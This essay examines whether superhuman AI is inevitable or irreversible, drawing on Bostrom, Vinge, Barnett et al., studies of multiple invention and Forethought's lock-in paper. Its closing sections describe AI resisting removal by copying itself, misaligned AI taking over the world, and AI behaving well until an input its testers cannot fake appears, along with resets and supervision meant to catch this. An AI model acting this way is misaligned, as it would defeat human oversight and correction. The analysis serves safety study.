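# Is superhuman AI inevitable? Irreversibility, path dependence and the objection to treating the future as fixed

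## What "inevitable", "irreversible" and "contingent" mean

Superhuman AI is artificial intelligence that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. No company has released such a system, but several are trying to build one, and people who follow the field disagree about whether anyone could still stop them. Some believe superhuman AI will come whatever anyone decides. Others think its arrival still depends on people's choices, and that calling it inevitable obscures those choices. A separate worry, which people on either side may share, is that nobody could undo such a system once it exists.

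Two related terms appear throughout the literature. "Superintelligence" usually means AI well beyond the best human minds. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) usually has a lower threshold. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) uses it for AI that can match or surpass human intelligence across a range of tasks.

The AI systems of 2026 already do long stretches of skilled work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR, which measures how well models complete long tasks, found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. That was near the top of what METR could measure without writing new tasks. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as early as 2027, with AI speeding up research in what could become a runaway loop.

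### Inevitable by when, and for whom

Calling something "inevitable" doesn't specify when it will happen. *On Inevitability* (2026) points out that almost anything, including human extinction, will happen over a long enough span. Leaving out the date makes it easy to go from "machines will surpass us eventually" to "so we may as well build them now". The second claim doesn't follow from the first, just as being mortal doesn't mean you will die this afternoon. The essay proposes writing "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years, so that anyone who calls AGI inevitable has to specify whether they mean 5-inevitable or 500-inevitable.

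A date is not enough, though, because what one actor cannot prevent another may be able to. So the definition needs an actor and a list of the actions open to that actor. Call the event E, the date t and the set of available actions A. Then E is inevitable by t for that actor if

P(E by t | a) ≥ 1 − ε for every action a in A,

where ε is some small number, say 0.05. In words: whatever the actor does, the event remains almost certain. A later date makes the condition easier to meet, since anything that arrives by 2030 has also arrived by 2050. A longer list of actions makes it harder, since each new action is another chance for the probability to fall.

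The same event can be inevitable for one actor and avoidable for another. In an example with invented numbers, a leading AI company considers closing its laboratory. Its rivals know the same methods and would hire its staff, so closing would lower the chance of superhuman AI by 2035 only from 97 percent to 95 percent. For the company, superhuman AI by that date is inevitable. If the governments of the countries with the laboratories and chip factories agreed to license large training runs and enforced the limit, the chance would fall to 30 percent. For these governments acting together, it is avoidable, though any one of them acting alone may be no more able to prevent it than the company.

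Such an agreement would have to stop only a few organisations. *On Inevitability* counts two companies at the frontier, both in one city and spending hundreds of billions of dollars to move it slightly forward, and only two countries in the race. The count of companies is debatable, since the essay itself describes researchers moving between three, but the argument would be nearly as strong with ten. However, the small number of companies does not show that Washington and Beijing would agree to stop them.

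Much of the disagreement is about that gap, which depends on what belongs in A. One question is whether a treaty is open to two governments that could sign it but whose present leaders never would. If "open" covers only what people will in fact choose, then everything that happens was inevitable. Philosophers call this conclusion fatalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* describes as the view that people can never act otherwise than they in fact do. A useful definition of inevitability has to count as open some actions that the actor will probably not take.

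A confident forecast therefore differs from a claim of inevitability. Suppose a forecaster gives the governments in the example a 10 percent chance of reaching their agreement. Her overall probability is 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.30, or about 90 percent. She can defend that figure and still think the governments could prevent the outcome. Fisher and Severini similarly distinguish two kinds of "transformationalists", their term for people who expect AI to change society profoundly. "Strong" transformationalists think the change is bound to happen, while "weak" ones think it is likely.

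A correct prediction would not prove inevitability either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who said in 1972 that the horse Red Rum would win the next year's Grand National. That person was right in 1972, but few people would conclude that the win was therefore bound to happen. If superhuman AI arrives in 2028, those who predicted its arrival will have been right, but it will still be an open question whether anyone could have prevented it.

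### Irreversible over what span

The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs one way. His example is that if Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, that afternoon of work is permanently lost. For "irreversible" to be a useful term, we have to specify what would count as restoring the earlier situation, who would restore it, and how long they have.

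The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, builds the last of these into its glossary. A disturbed state is irreversible "on a given time scale" if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the time scale of interest. For a technology, deliberate repair matters more than natural recovery, so the definition here runs in terms of actions. Let B be the actions still open to an actor after E has happened. Then E is irreversible for that actor over a span h if

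P(earlier situation restored within h | E, b) ≤ ε for every action b in B.

B can be much smaller than A, since some events destroy the means of undoing them. Whether a loss counts as irreversible also depends on how complete the repair has to be. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state or when what can be done is not enough.

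The two properties vary independently, as ordinary life shows:

| | Irreversible | Reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Inevitable | A woman of forty dies within the next hundred years. | A healthy adult becomes sleepy within the next two days. A night's sleep puts it right. |
| Avoidable | A man burns the only print of a family photograph. | A man paints his kitchen a colour he hates. He can repaint it. |

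Nobody can restore a burned photograph, but that doesn't show whether the person who burned it had to. Similarly, proof that no one could ever undo superhuman AI wouldn't show whether anyone has to build it.

### Why the avoidable, irreversible case matters most

If anything, irreversibility makes an open choice weigh more. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, give a way to put numbers on this. Take some feature of the world that contributes value, good or bad, and some decision that affects how long it lasts. Let T be the time the feature lasts given the decision, ΔT the part of that time which would not have occurred without it, and ΔV the value that the decision adds. Then

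- persistence is T,
- contingency is ΔT / T,
- significance is ΔV / ΔT, the average value per unit of the extra time.

When the three are multiplied, everything cancels except ΔV. Suppose a feature lasts a thousand years. If it would have lasted those years without the decision, contingency is 0 and the decision adds nothing, however permanent the feature. If it exists only because of the decision, contingency is 1 and all thousand years count. In the intermediate case, which is the interesting one for AI, the decision starts the feature fifty years early but doesn't change when it ends, so contingency is 50 / 1,000, or 5 percent. Someone who thinks superhuman AI is bound to come eventually, and that a given company only hastens it, is claiming that the company's contingency is low, though the persistence may still be enormous.

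Uncertainty adds a second reason for care, which economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that an irreversible step will turn out to be worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4. Taking it now has an expected value of 6 − 4.8 = 1.2, so it looks worth taking. But if waiting a year would reveal which outcome is true, one could take the step only in the good case, for an expected value of 6. Waiting is better as long as the delay itself reduces the expected value by less than 4.8.

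The advantage of waiting depends on both properties. If the step could be undone without loss, there would be no need to wait, because one could take it now and reverse it if it went badly. If the step were going to happen regardless, waiting would not preserve any choice about whether to take it.

Sunstein concludes that regulators facing an uncertain and irreversible loss should be willing to pay something to stay flexible. The research organisation RAND has applied much the same idea to AI. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises its paper on American strategy as arguing that the United States should spend money now to preserve its options because so much about the path to superintelligence is unknown.

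But delay also causes irreversible losses. In Sunstein's example, if a project to drill for oil in Alaska is put off for five years, nobody gets the oil when they otherwise would have. The same applies to any medicines that a faster AI industry would have produced sooner. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to think harder before taking the step, but the losses from taking it and from delaying it still have to be weighed case by case.

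### Whether, when, in what form, and what follows

People often answer one question about the future of AI with evidence about another. The separate questions are whether superhuman AI will arrive, when it would arrive, what form it would take, and how it would affect people's lives. Timing matters because a thirty-year delay would give legislators and safety researchers thirty more years to work. The form could be a single system or thousands, controlled by one firm, one state or nobody in particular.

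One common argument is that evolution built the brain in small steps and could not plan ahead, so engineers should eventually be able to do better. *On Inevitability* finds this reasonable, and it does support the claim that superhuman AI is possible and perhaps that it will exist some day. It has no bearing on whether that will happen in the next ten years, or on who will own the result. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge was unusually open about separating the question of whether it would happen from the question of how. Fisher and Severini recount that in 1983 he was surer that a technological "singularity" was coming than of how it would come. He thought the second question unimportant, but it matters a great deal to anyone who cares what form AI takes.

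Fisher and Severini similarly complain that public debate since 2023 has mostly asked whether AGI will be a catastrophe or a blessing, and has skipped the prior question of whether it will transform society at all. A person can expect AGI to arrive but doubt that it will transform society. A person can also think AGI is unavoidable but that nearly everything about its form is still open to choice, in which case calling it "inevitable" answers only a small part of what people want to know.

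### Contingency, fate and the laws of physics

An outcome is contingent if it could have turned out otherwise, given different choices or accidents that were really possible. Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, a thesis on how historians explain science, draws the possible histories as lines on a chart. An outcome was inevitable if the lines converge on it and contingent if they fan out. In his example, the attempt to kill Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 could have failed. If the First World War also breaks out in the histories where he survives, it was inevitable in this sense; otherwise it was contingent on the assassin's success.

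Contingency comes in degrees. The paper *Historical contingency* ties it to sensitivity to initial conditions, so the more a small early difference changes the result, the more contingent the result is. Path dependence, in which the outcome depends on the order of earlier events, is closely related. Contingency can also decrease over time. Bouterse notes that, on the contingent view of science, the science of 2065 was much more fixed in 2015 than in 1915, because by then many of the events that could have changed its course had already happened. A contingent outcome need not be under anyone's control. For example, a war that depended on a pistol shot could have turned out differently, even though no foreign ministry chose where the bullet went.

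None of this depends on whether physics is deterministic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines causal determinism as the thesis that, given the state of the world at one time, natural law fixes everything afterwards. Bouterse's lines can diverge in such a world as easily as in any other, since slightly different starting points may lead to very different ends. If the laws of nature have already settled whether superhuman AI arrives, they have done so through the decisions of engineers and legislators, and a different decision could still have led to a different result.

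In this report, fatalism means the belief that an outcome will come about whatever one does, so acting to change it is pointless. In everyday speech, the word means resignation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a traditional form in which the gods or some purpose in the universe guarantees that certain events will occur "no matter what we do".

A claim that something is inevitable need not be fatalistic. A fatalist assumes, without examining the options, that nothing can change the outcome. A doctor who tells a patient that no treatment will save him has considered the available treatments, and a new drug could prove her wrong.

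Technological determinism is the narrower doctrine that technology develops by its own logic and largely decides how society changes. Critics use the label mostly to dismiss opponents. In a 2015 typology, the political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to make the concept useful again by asking how much weight a claim gives to each of two tendencies, technology's autonomy from human direction and its power to shape society. Someone can believe that the printing press remade Europe without believing that anything compelled Gutenberg to build it. With AI, "someone will build it regardless" is a claim about autonomy and "it will remake work and politics" is a claim about social shaping, so evidence for the second gives little support to the first.

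Dafoe also argued that determinists and their critics may each be right at a different scale. People visibly make choices inside one laboratory in one year, but over a century and across a continent, military and economic competition may eliminate the societies that chose differently. On this account, technology can follow a predictable course without having a will of its own.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, cites Dafoe and distinguishes strong and weak forms of technological determinism. In the strong form, technology follows its own internal logic and determines social change. In the weak form, society resists, but technical momentum has more influence. He grants that determinists are good at identifying hard limits, such as energy supply, but objects that they leave out institutions and organised opposition, which can change a technology's course. He prefers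 an image from Roland's *War and Technology* (2016), in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. People therefore choose both when they invent a technology and when they adopt it. The image assumes that people can decline to adopt a technology, but believers in inevitability reply that they can't once a rival has adopted it.

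## The case that superhuman AI will be built whatever anyone decides

The argument from rivals is only one part of the case. People have believed since at least 1863 that machines will overtake humans, and the early believers gave other reasons.

### From Butler to Bostrom

In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled "Darwin Among the Machines" and signed "Cellarius". Cellarius was Samuel Butler, who later wrote the novel *Erewhon*. Butler applied the theory of evolution to machinery. He wrote that machines also descend from simpler ancestors, but are selected for their usefulness to people rather than by natural selection. Because people keep improving the machines that serve them, including the machines' ability to regulate themselves, he thought it was "simply a question of time" before machines overtook their makers.

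Butler then called for the immediate destruction of every machine, and said that if readers thought this impossible, it proved humanity was already enslaved. The letter is partly a joke (its example of a vestigial organ is the knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe), but later writers took seriously its idea that many small, sensible improvements can add up to an outcome nobody chose. Butler gave no date more specific than "in the course of ages".

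A century later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good described how the last stage might go. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

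Good was wrong about when the first ultraintelligent machine would be built, and he never claimed that nobody could prevent it. He wanted people to build it early because he thought human survival depended on doing so. He contributes to the case for inevitability by showing how much could be at stake. If the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make, a country that came second could lose far more than it would in an ordinary technical race.

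In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that competition would defeat any ban. He used "Singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the runaway progress he expected to follow. He wrote that if the Singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understands the threat and is terrified of it. He argued that each advance in automation brings such a compelling economic, military or even artistic advantage that outlawing such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Fisher and Severini note that his 1983 account did not include this appeal to competition.

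Vinge allowed that the Singularity might be impossible, since some researchers suspected that the computers of 1992 fell short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also thought people could influence how it began, as a small push can decide how an avalanche starts. But he expected competition to limit that influence. He argued that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, and that competitors would prefer the machine without them.

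The inventor Ray Kurzweil bases his argument more on growth curves than on rivalry. In Fisher and Severini's account, he accepts that each single technology eventually levels off, but argues that its successor climbs more steeply, so that progress as a whole stays exponential and reaches a Singularity in the mid-2040s. His long-standing critic Theodore Modis replies that anything subject to competition meets natural limits. Neither kind of curve is a safe guide. Modis forecast that internet use would level off at about 72 percent, but in the United States it is now around 92 percent. A curve fitted to years when nobody was trying to stop a technology is also poor evidence about whether anyone could stop it.

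The most careful version of this idea is the technological completion conjecture, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It states that people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology", provided that "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease". A technology is possible in this sense if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

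He argues that neglecting a line of research only postpones its results. Researchers may reach the same capability by an indirect route, or general progress may make the neglected route so easy that it takes very little effort. As an invented example, suppose building a superhuman system costs $1 billion today and the cost halves every two years. It would cost about $1 million after twenty years and about $1,000 after forty, so a ban that at first had to restrain only a few companies would eventually have to restrain almost everybody.

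The condition is about research as a whole, so it would still hold if governments banned only AI research, and the conjecture predicts that such a ban would eventually fail. However, Bostrom says the conjecture could be false in two ways. A capability might be so difficult that no amount of effort would ever reach it. Or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed, even though research continued. A lasting ban on superhuman AI would be an example of the second, so anyone who cites the conjecture to prove that such a ban must fail is assuming what they set out to prove.

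The conjecture also includes no date, and Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability doesn't mean using it. He allows that if human history were rerun, there might be no Industrial Revolution. So the conjecture supports the claim that superhuman AI will be built some day if research continues, but not that it will be built by 2035 whatever governments do.

### "The future of AI is already written"

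Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go further in *The future of AI is already written*, arguing that it makes little difference whether their company, Mechanize, pursues its work on automating jobs. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, rather than to the ship's captain people like to picture choosing a course. Barriers can slow the water, they argue, but it still gets to the bottom.

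The case begins with the way technologies depend on one another. People had to learn to grind lenses before they could make telescopes, and to generate electricity before they could make electric lighting. Discoveries therefore come in a rough order that nobody chose, which proponents call the "tech tree". This order is hard to dispute, but it only limits what people can build at a given time. It doesn't show that they will build whatever becomes possible.

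Barnett and colleagues cite inventions that different people made independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium without knowing of each other. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in 1937. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and on the same day Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice describing an almost identical design.

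They extend the pattern to AI with a calculation. From Nvidia's revenue, they infer that enough computing power to train a model at the level of GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later, in 2022, which fits their claim that invention follows quickly once the means exist. But this is one case, and Nvidia's revenue depends on what customers decide to buy. If governments had rationed advanced chips in 2015, the computing power would have become available later. The calculation suggests that AI companies quickly use the computing power they have, but it doesn't show that the supply of chips was beyond anyone's control.

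Their next evidence is convergence between isolated societies. When Hernán Cortés met the Aztecs in 1519, their civilisation had developed separately from his for over 10,000 years, yet it had irrigated farming, street grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues compare this with the eyes of vertebrates and octopuses, which evolved separately into much the same camera-like design. They conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

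The similarities are real, but some took much longer to appear in one place than in another. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia more than two thousand years before it appeared in Mesoamerica. The Aztecs faced Cortés without iron or guns, and although Mesoamerican craftsmen put wheels on small clay figures, there is no evidence that anyone there built carts. With delays this long, we can infer very little from the similarities about what must happen by 2035.

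Barnett and colleagues respond to the objection that societies have held some technologies back, such as human cloning and, in the United States, nuclear power. They argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil and gas do nearly the same job for nearly the same price, and that cloning would take decades or longer to give anyone a competitive advantage. They consider technologies with unique capabilities the real test, and cite the spread of nuclear weapons and the failure of American controls on encryption. They conclude that attempts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, though they accept that governments may be able to delay such a technology or regulate its use.

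They think AI clearly belongs in this class. A machine could in principle do any task, so AI can raise productivity in almost every part of the economy, and a country that declines it will soon fall far behind.

Finally, they argue that this AI will replace workers as well as help them. Their example is cleaning rooms. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in each room, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms at once without a cleaner.

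A hypothetical example shows why replacing workers tends to win out over giving them better tools. A cleaner who earns $20 an hour and cleans one room an hour costs $20 a room. Tools that make her four times as fast cut that to $5. A robot that cleans one room an hour, as she did without tools, but costs only $3 an hour to run, cuts it to $3. Better tools could make her competitive again, but the price of a room will always include some pay for her time, while the robot's cost can keep falling.

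The robot in this example beats the cleaner only on price. Cheap, mediocre machines could take over many jobs, so full automation is a different milestone from superhuman AI. But automation also gives companies a reason to want more capable machines, because once a company has removed people from a process, the ability of its machines limits the results.

Barnett and colleagues conclude that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to do it. They also think full automation would be good, mainly because of the wealth and medical cures it could bring. Someone could accept either claim without the other. They end the essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize, so they have something to gain from persuading readers.

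### How often people invent the same thing twice

The research behind the second step goes back to the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922), whose *Are Inventions Inevitable?* listed 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and that it does not depend on any single inventor. *Simultaneous Invention* quotes some of their cases. For instance, four astronomers in four countries discovered sunspots in 1611, and four scientists separately formulated the conservation of energy in 1847.

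By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had collected 261 examples of independent multiple discovery. He thought this was the normal pattern in science, and that only discoveries made once needed explaining. More recently the legal scholar Mark Lemley wrote in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that almost every significant new technology had been invented by two or more teams working independently at nearly the same time.

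In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton calls discoveries "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and a good number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. The second condition is easier to influence than the first, because investigators' attention depends on salaries, grants and the law, whereas knowledge is hard to take away once it exists.

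A list of examples also can't show how common independent discovery is. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy points out that Ogburn and Thomas counted the multiples but not the inventions with only one inventor. He collects studies that try to count both. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said someone had already beaten them to their current project. If they were on average halfway through, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5 percent. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein model in a shared database before publication, the figure was 2.9 percent. It was far lower for American patents. Between 1998 and 2014, the patent office issued 1,329 decisions in disputes over who had invented something first, against roughly 6.3 million successful applications.

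Clancy then asks what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If the chance that someone else publishes it is r each year, the chance that nobody has done so after twenty years is (1 − r)²⁰, or 54 to 67 percent when r is 2 to 3 percent. Most ordinary papers might therefore have stayed unwritten for decades if the original researchers had dropped them.

Important ideas attract more people, however. Clancy reports that the most popular group of proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical one. If the extra attention raises an idea's yearly chance of discovery to 10 percent, the chance that it goes undiscovered for twenty years falls to 12 percent. He concludes that the main trunk of human knowledge is fairly secure but that the positions of the branches are not. The ideas most at risk of being missed are those whose importance nobody sees beforehand, and the importance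 of superhuman AI is already widely recognized.

*How Common Is Multiple Invention?* supports the point about importance with a count of about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970. For 105 of them (55 percent), more than one person had at least described a workable idea or made a serious attempt. For 72 (38 percent), more than one had succeeded or come close. Both figures are high, but well short of Lemley's "almost all". The share that someone else would have invented anyway may be higher than either figure, because people usually stop trying to invent something once they hear that it exists.

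The count depends on how "the same invention" is defined. Julius Lilienfeld patented an idea for a transistor in 1926, but he counts as an inventor of it only under a loose definition, because he probably never built one and the materials of the time would almost certainly have kept it from working. Charles Parsons and Gustaf de Laval both count as inventors of the steam turbine, though their turbines were of different types. The more detailed the description of an invention, the fewer inventors it will have, and there may be only one. "Superhuman AI" is a very broad description, so the evidence on multiples gives more support to the claim that someone would build it than to any claim about what form it would take.

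It is just as hard to establish that parallel inventions were independent, because some have a shared source. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, but Hancock apparently started after examining a sample of Goodyear's. Kang and Bekkers (2022) note in *The determinants of parallel invention* that even the case of Bell and Gray is disputed. They studied engineers from 53 companies who met about every two months between 1999 and 2010 to set standards for mobile phones. Similar patents were more likely when companies had received the same technical information, and more likely again, by a factor of up to about five, when the inventors had attended the same meeting.

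When scientists stop sharing research, the topics they study diverge. Clancy reports that during the First World War, the share of scientists' citations that went to work from the other side fell 85 percent from its pre-war level, and the topics the two sides studied diverged more each year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole fields that Americans barely worked on. After the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for twenty years to a Soviet colleague and found that people there had done a lot of work on such problems.

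This evidence has mixed implications for AI. As long as researchers publish and change employers freely, any company that drops out is easy to replace. But companies are replaceable partly because of this sharing, which governments or companies could restrict.

### How competition selects technologies

Multiple invention explains why a technology appears, but not why a society that dislikes the technology would have to adopt it. Vinge appealed to human competitiveness, but the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism he calls military-economic adaptationism, which doesn't require anyone to be especially competitive.

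Competition between societies works like natural selection. Societies differ in which technologies they accept, and some technologies make a society richer or stronger in war. Over time, the societies that accept those technologies conquer the others, outgrow them or frighten them into copying.

The speed of this process depends on how large the advantage is. If two countries start with equal economies, and one declines a technology and grows by 2 percent a year while the other adopts it and grows by 3 percent, the first country's share of their combined output falls from 50 percent to about 45 percent in twenty years. Many voters would accept that. If the adopter grows by 10 percent a year instead, the share falls to about 18 percent, and the first country may no longer be able to defend itself. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to create the larger kind of gap.

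*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to their essay by a writer who also believes that technology largely shapes society, objects that incentives can take a very long time to have their effect, just as water runs downhill but some of it stays in glaciers. The Amish, for instance, still exist despite the pressures of the modern economy. They show that a community can decline useful technology for generations, but they are weaker evidence about states, because they live under the protection of a country with a modern army. The reply also concedes that less efficient societies would have been conquered in a feudal age.

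A more serious difficulty is that selection works only when societies make different choices. A country that declines a technology falls behind only if another country adopts it. If all the countries able to build superhuman AI declined together, none would lose ground to the others. Each would still be tempted to build it, and whether they could trust one another not to is a separate question about the race between them. But Dafoe's mechanism describes societies that decide separately, so it cannot show that coordination is impossible.

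Selection also favours only what helps the society that adopts it. If the builders of a superhuman system can't control it, the country that builds it first may gain nothing. A government might still build it in the mistaken belief that it would bring an advantage. Selection corrects such mistakes over many rounds, as reckless societies fail and others learn from them, but there may be no later rounds if a technology does irreversible damage the first time.

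### From "no single inventor" to "no joint decision"

The case is strongest when its parts are combined. Many groups can do the work, so one group's withdrawal would make little difference. Each has a great deal to gain, and general progress keeps making the work cheaper. These are good reasons to think that a single company, and perhaps a single country, cannot prevent superhuman AI by choosing not to build it.

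The step from there to "nobody can prevent it" is much weaker, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose k groups work independently and each has a chance p of succeeding in any year. The chance that none of them has succeeded after n years is

(1 − p)^(kn).

If ten groups each have a 10 percent chance of success per year, the probability that none succeeds within ten years is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If one group gives up, the probability becomes 0.9⁹⁰, or about 1 in 13,000. Success is practically certain either way, as we would expect from the history of multiple invention.

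If an agreement lowered every group's annual chance to 0.5 percent, for example by limiting access to chips, the probability that nobody succeeds within ten years would be 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61 percent. The agreement would change the odds of every attempt, whereas one group quitting would remove only a tenth of the attempts. These numbers are invented, and such an agreement may be impossible to reach or enforce. But the example of Hall and Héroult can't show that it is, because nobody was trying to stop them. The same is true of nearly all the inventors on these lists.

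Defenders of inevitability can fairly reply that an imperfect ban delays a technology rather than preventing it, and Barnett and colleagues say much the same about their stream. Over fifty years, the same agreement leaves only an 8 percent chance that nobody succeeds. If costs fall as Bostrom expects, the annual chance of success would rise and the agreement would fail sooner, unless enforcement also improved. But in this example the agreement moves the point at which success becomes more likely than not from the first year to the fourteenth, and dismissing that delay assumes that nothing important could happen in the meantime.

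Barnett and colleagues also narrow their claim as their essay goes on. They first claim that humanity develops roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever people choose. After they discuss nuclear power and cloning, the claim covers only technologies with quick, overwhelming and irreplaceable advantages. This version is easier to believe, but it has much less evidence behind it. The examples of aluminium smelting and sunspots no longer support it, which leaves a short list of cases, like nuclear weapons and encryption, in which governments tried to hold back something powerful.

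The argument also risks circularity. If a society gives up a technology, a defender can always say that its advantage must not have been decisive. Barnett and colleagues partly avoid this by naming criteria that can be checked before anyone knows whether a ban has worked: the advantage has to be large, it has to come quickly, and nothing else can provide it. Their treatment of cloning is less reassuring, because they say that one generation without it tells us relatively little. That may be true, but it means that restraint would have to last for many decades before it counted against their argument.

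For superhuman AI, the criterion most open to doubt is that nothing else can provide the advantage. Governments that prohibited it could still allow weaker AI, and if weaker AI delivered most of the medicines and economic growth, superhuman AI would be closer to nuclear power than to nuclear weapons. The argument about cleaning rooms is meant to rule out such a compromise by showing what an employer loses by keeping a person in the process. But it compares AI that helps workers with AI that replaces them, and a machine can replace a cleaner or an accountant without outperforming people at nearly all intellectual work. To show that stopping at that point would leave any country at too great a disadvantage, Barnett and colleagues would need to estimate how much more superhuman AI would be worth, and their essay doesn't do this.

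## The case that its arrival could not be undone

Whether or not superhuman AI was inevitable, people might come to regret building it, as they came to regret putting lead in petrol. Getting rid of leaded petrol took decades, but drivers can no longer buy it anywhere in the world. The companies that sold it could lobby against a ban, but superhuman AI might itself resist removal by copying itself and running a police force, either for the people who control it or for goals of its own. Societies might also come to depend on it so heavily that switching it off would do more harm than leaving it on.

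### Lock-in as a fall in uncertainty

The most detailed argument that AI could make features of the future permanent is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They assume AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, and ask what a government or other institution could do with it. They define a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a certain time if it was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability afterwards.

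Suppose ten systems of government each have a 10 percent chance of ruling the world in the very long run. Then a war raises one system's chance to 91 percent and cuts the others to 1 percent each. The war has locked in that system, even if it doesn't take power for another century.

Finnveden and colleagues mean the probabilities that an extremely well-informed observer would give after watching millions of civilisations like ours, while still treating the weather as random. If anyone's opinion could set these probabilities, reading a good history book would count as lock-in.

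They reject the definition in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which counts something as locked in when it is almost impossible to change, because how hard it is to change depends on who is trying. A law that a dictator could repeal at any time but never will can still be locked in. Conversely, the burned photograph from the first section is gone for good, but its loss leaves humanity's long-run future as uncertain as before.

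Lock-in can also be good. Many people would like to make some human rights permanent, and Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might resist all changes except a few kinds that its founders endorse, such as those made by democratic vote. MacAskill, one of the philosophers who proposed the framework of persistence and contingency, argued in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin that going further and locking in today's best guesses would risk making permanent some errors that nobody can yet see.

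### How an institution could last for millions of years

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years and the Aztec empire about a century. Finnveden and colleagues attribute the instability of past states to foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology and internal rebellion. They argue that AI could remove all these causes if an institution can preserve its goal, keep acting on it and fend off everyone who would stop it.

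Preserving the goal is the easiest part. An institution could store a whole mind, either an emulated human brain or an AI that had discussed difficult cases with the founders at length. Later officials could start it up and ask it about new issues. People who have only a written text, such as a constitution or the Bible, can't ask its writers what they think of gene editing.

A stored mind is a long string of bits, and hardware sometimes corrupts bits. The simplest remedy is to keep several copies, compare them regularly and correct any copy that disagrees with the majority. If each copy of a bit has an independent 1 percent chance of flipping between checks, the chance that most copies flip before the next check is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies, 1 in 100,000 with five and 1 in 3 million with seven. With fifteen copies checked every year, the chance of losing the bit within a million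 years is less than one in a million.

Better codes need less storage. The noisy-channel theorem, a result in information theory, implies that the error rate for long enough messages can be made as low as anyone likes using a constant multiple of the original storage. Computation needs protection too, because errors accumulate from one operation to the next. One method is to run each part several times and use the most common answer. Protecting w operations this way takes a total number of operations proportional to w log w, so going from a million operations to a trillion only doubles the overhead per operation.

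This assumes that errors are independent. A meteorite that hits a computer destroys every copy stored on it, so the institution would have to spread its copies around the world. Then only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

It is harder to make the institution keep acting on the goal. Past rulers relied on soldiers and officials who had goals of their own. AI could replace them, but only if someone can build AI that reliably pursues the goal its makers intended. Building such AI is called the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier version, because AI at about human level would be enough for its purposes and the institution could ban competing systems, giving it time for slow and expensive checks. They think that if the problem remains unsolved but people keep building more capable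 systems, the most likely result is misaligned AI ruling the world, which would be no easier to undo.

Even a well-aligned system has to keep learning, and learning might change its values. Error correction would not prevent this, because the hardware would store the changed values perfectly. The paper proposes resetting AI systems to a tested state as often as their work allows. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original mind, give them the evidence in different orders and see whether they agree. Systems that had learned less would supervise those that had learned more. If some argument kept changing the systems' values, the institution could prevent them from encountering it. In the extreme case, the institution could halt philosophy or technological progress altogether.

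These checks have gaps. A vote among identical copies removes random errors but not the flaws they all share. And an AI might behave well until it encounters something its testers can't fake, such as the prime factors of a very large number, which are easy to verify but very hard to find. Finnveden and colleagues raise this second problem and suggest extra supervision when such an input appears, along with tools for reading a system's internal computations. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay could eventually build AI that is transparent enough.

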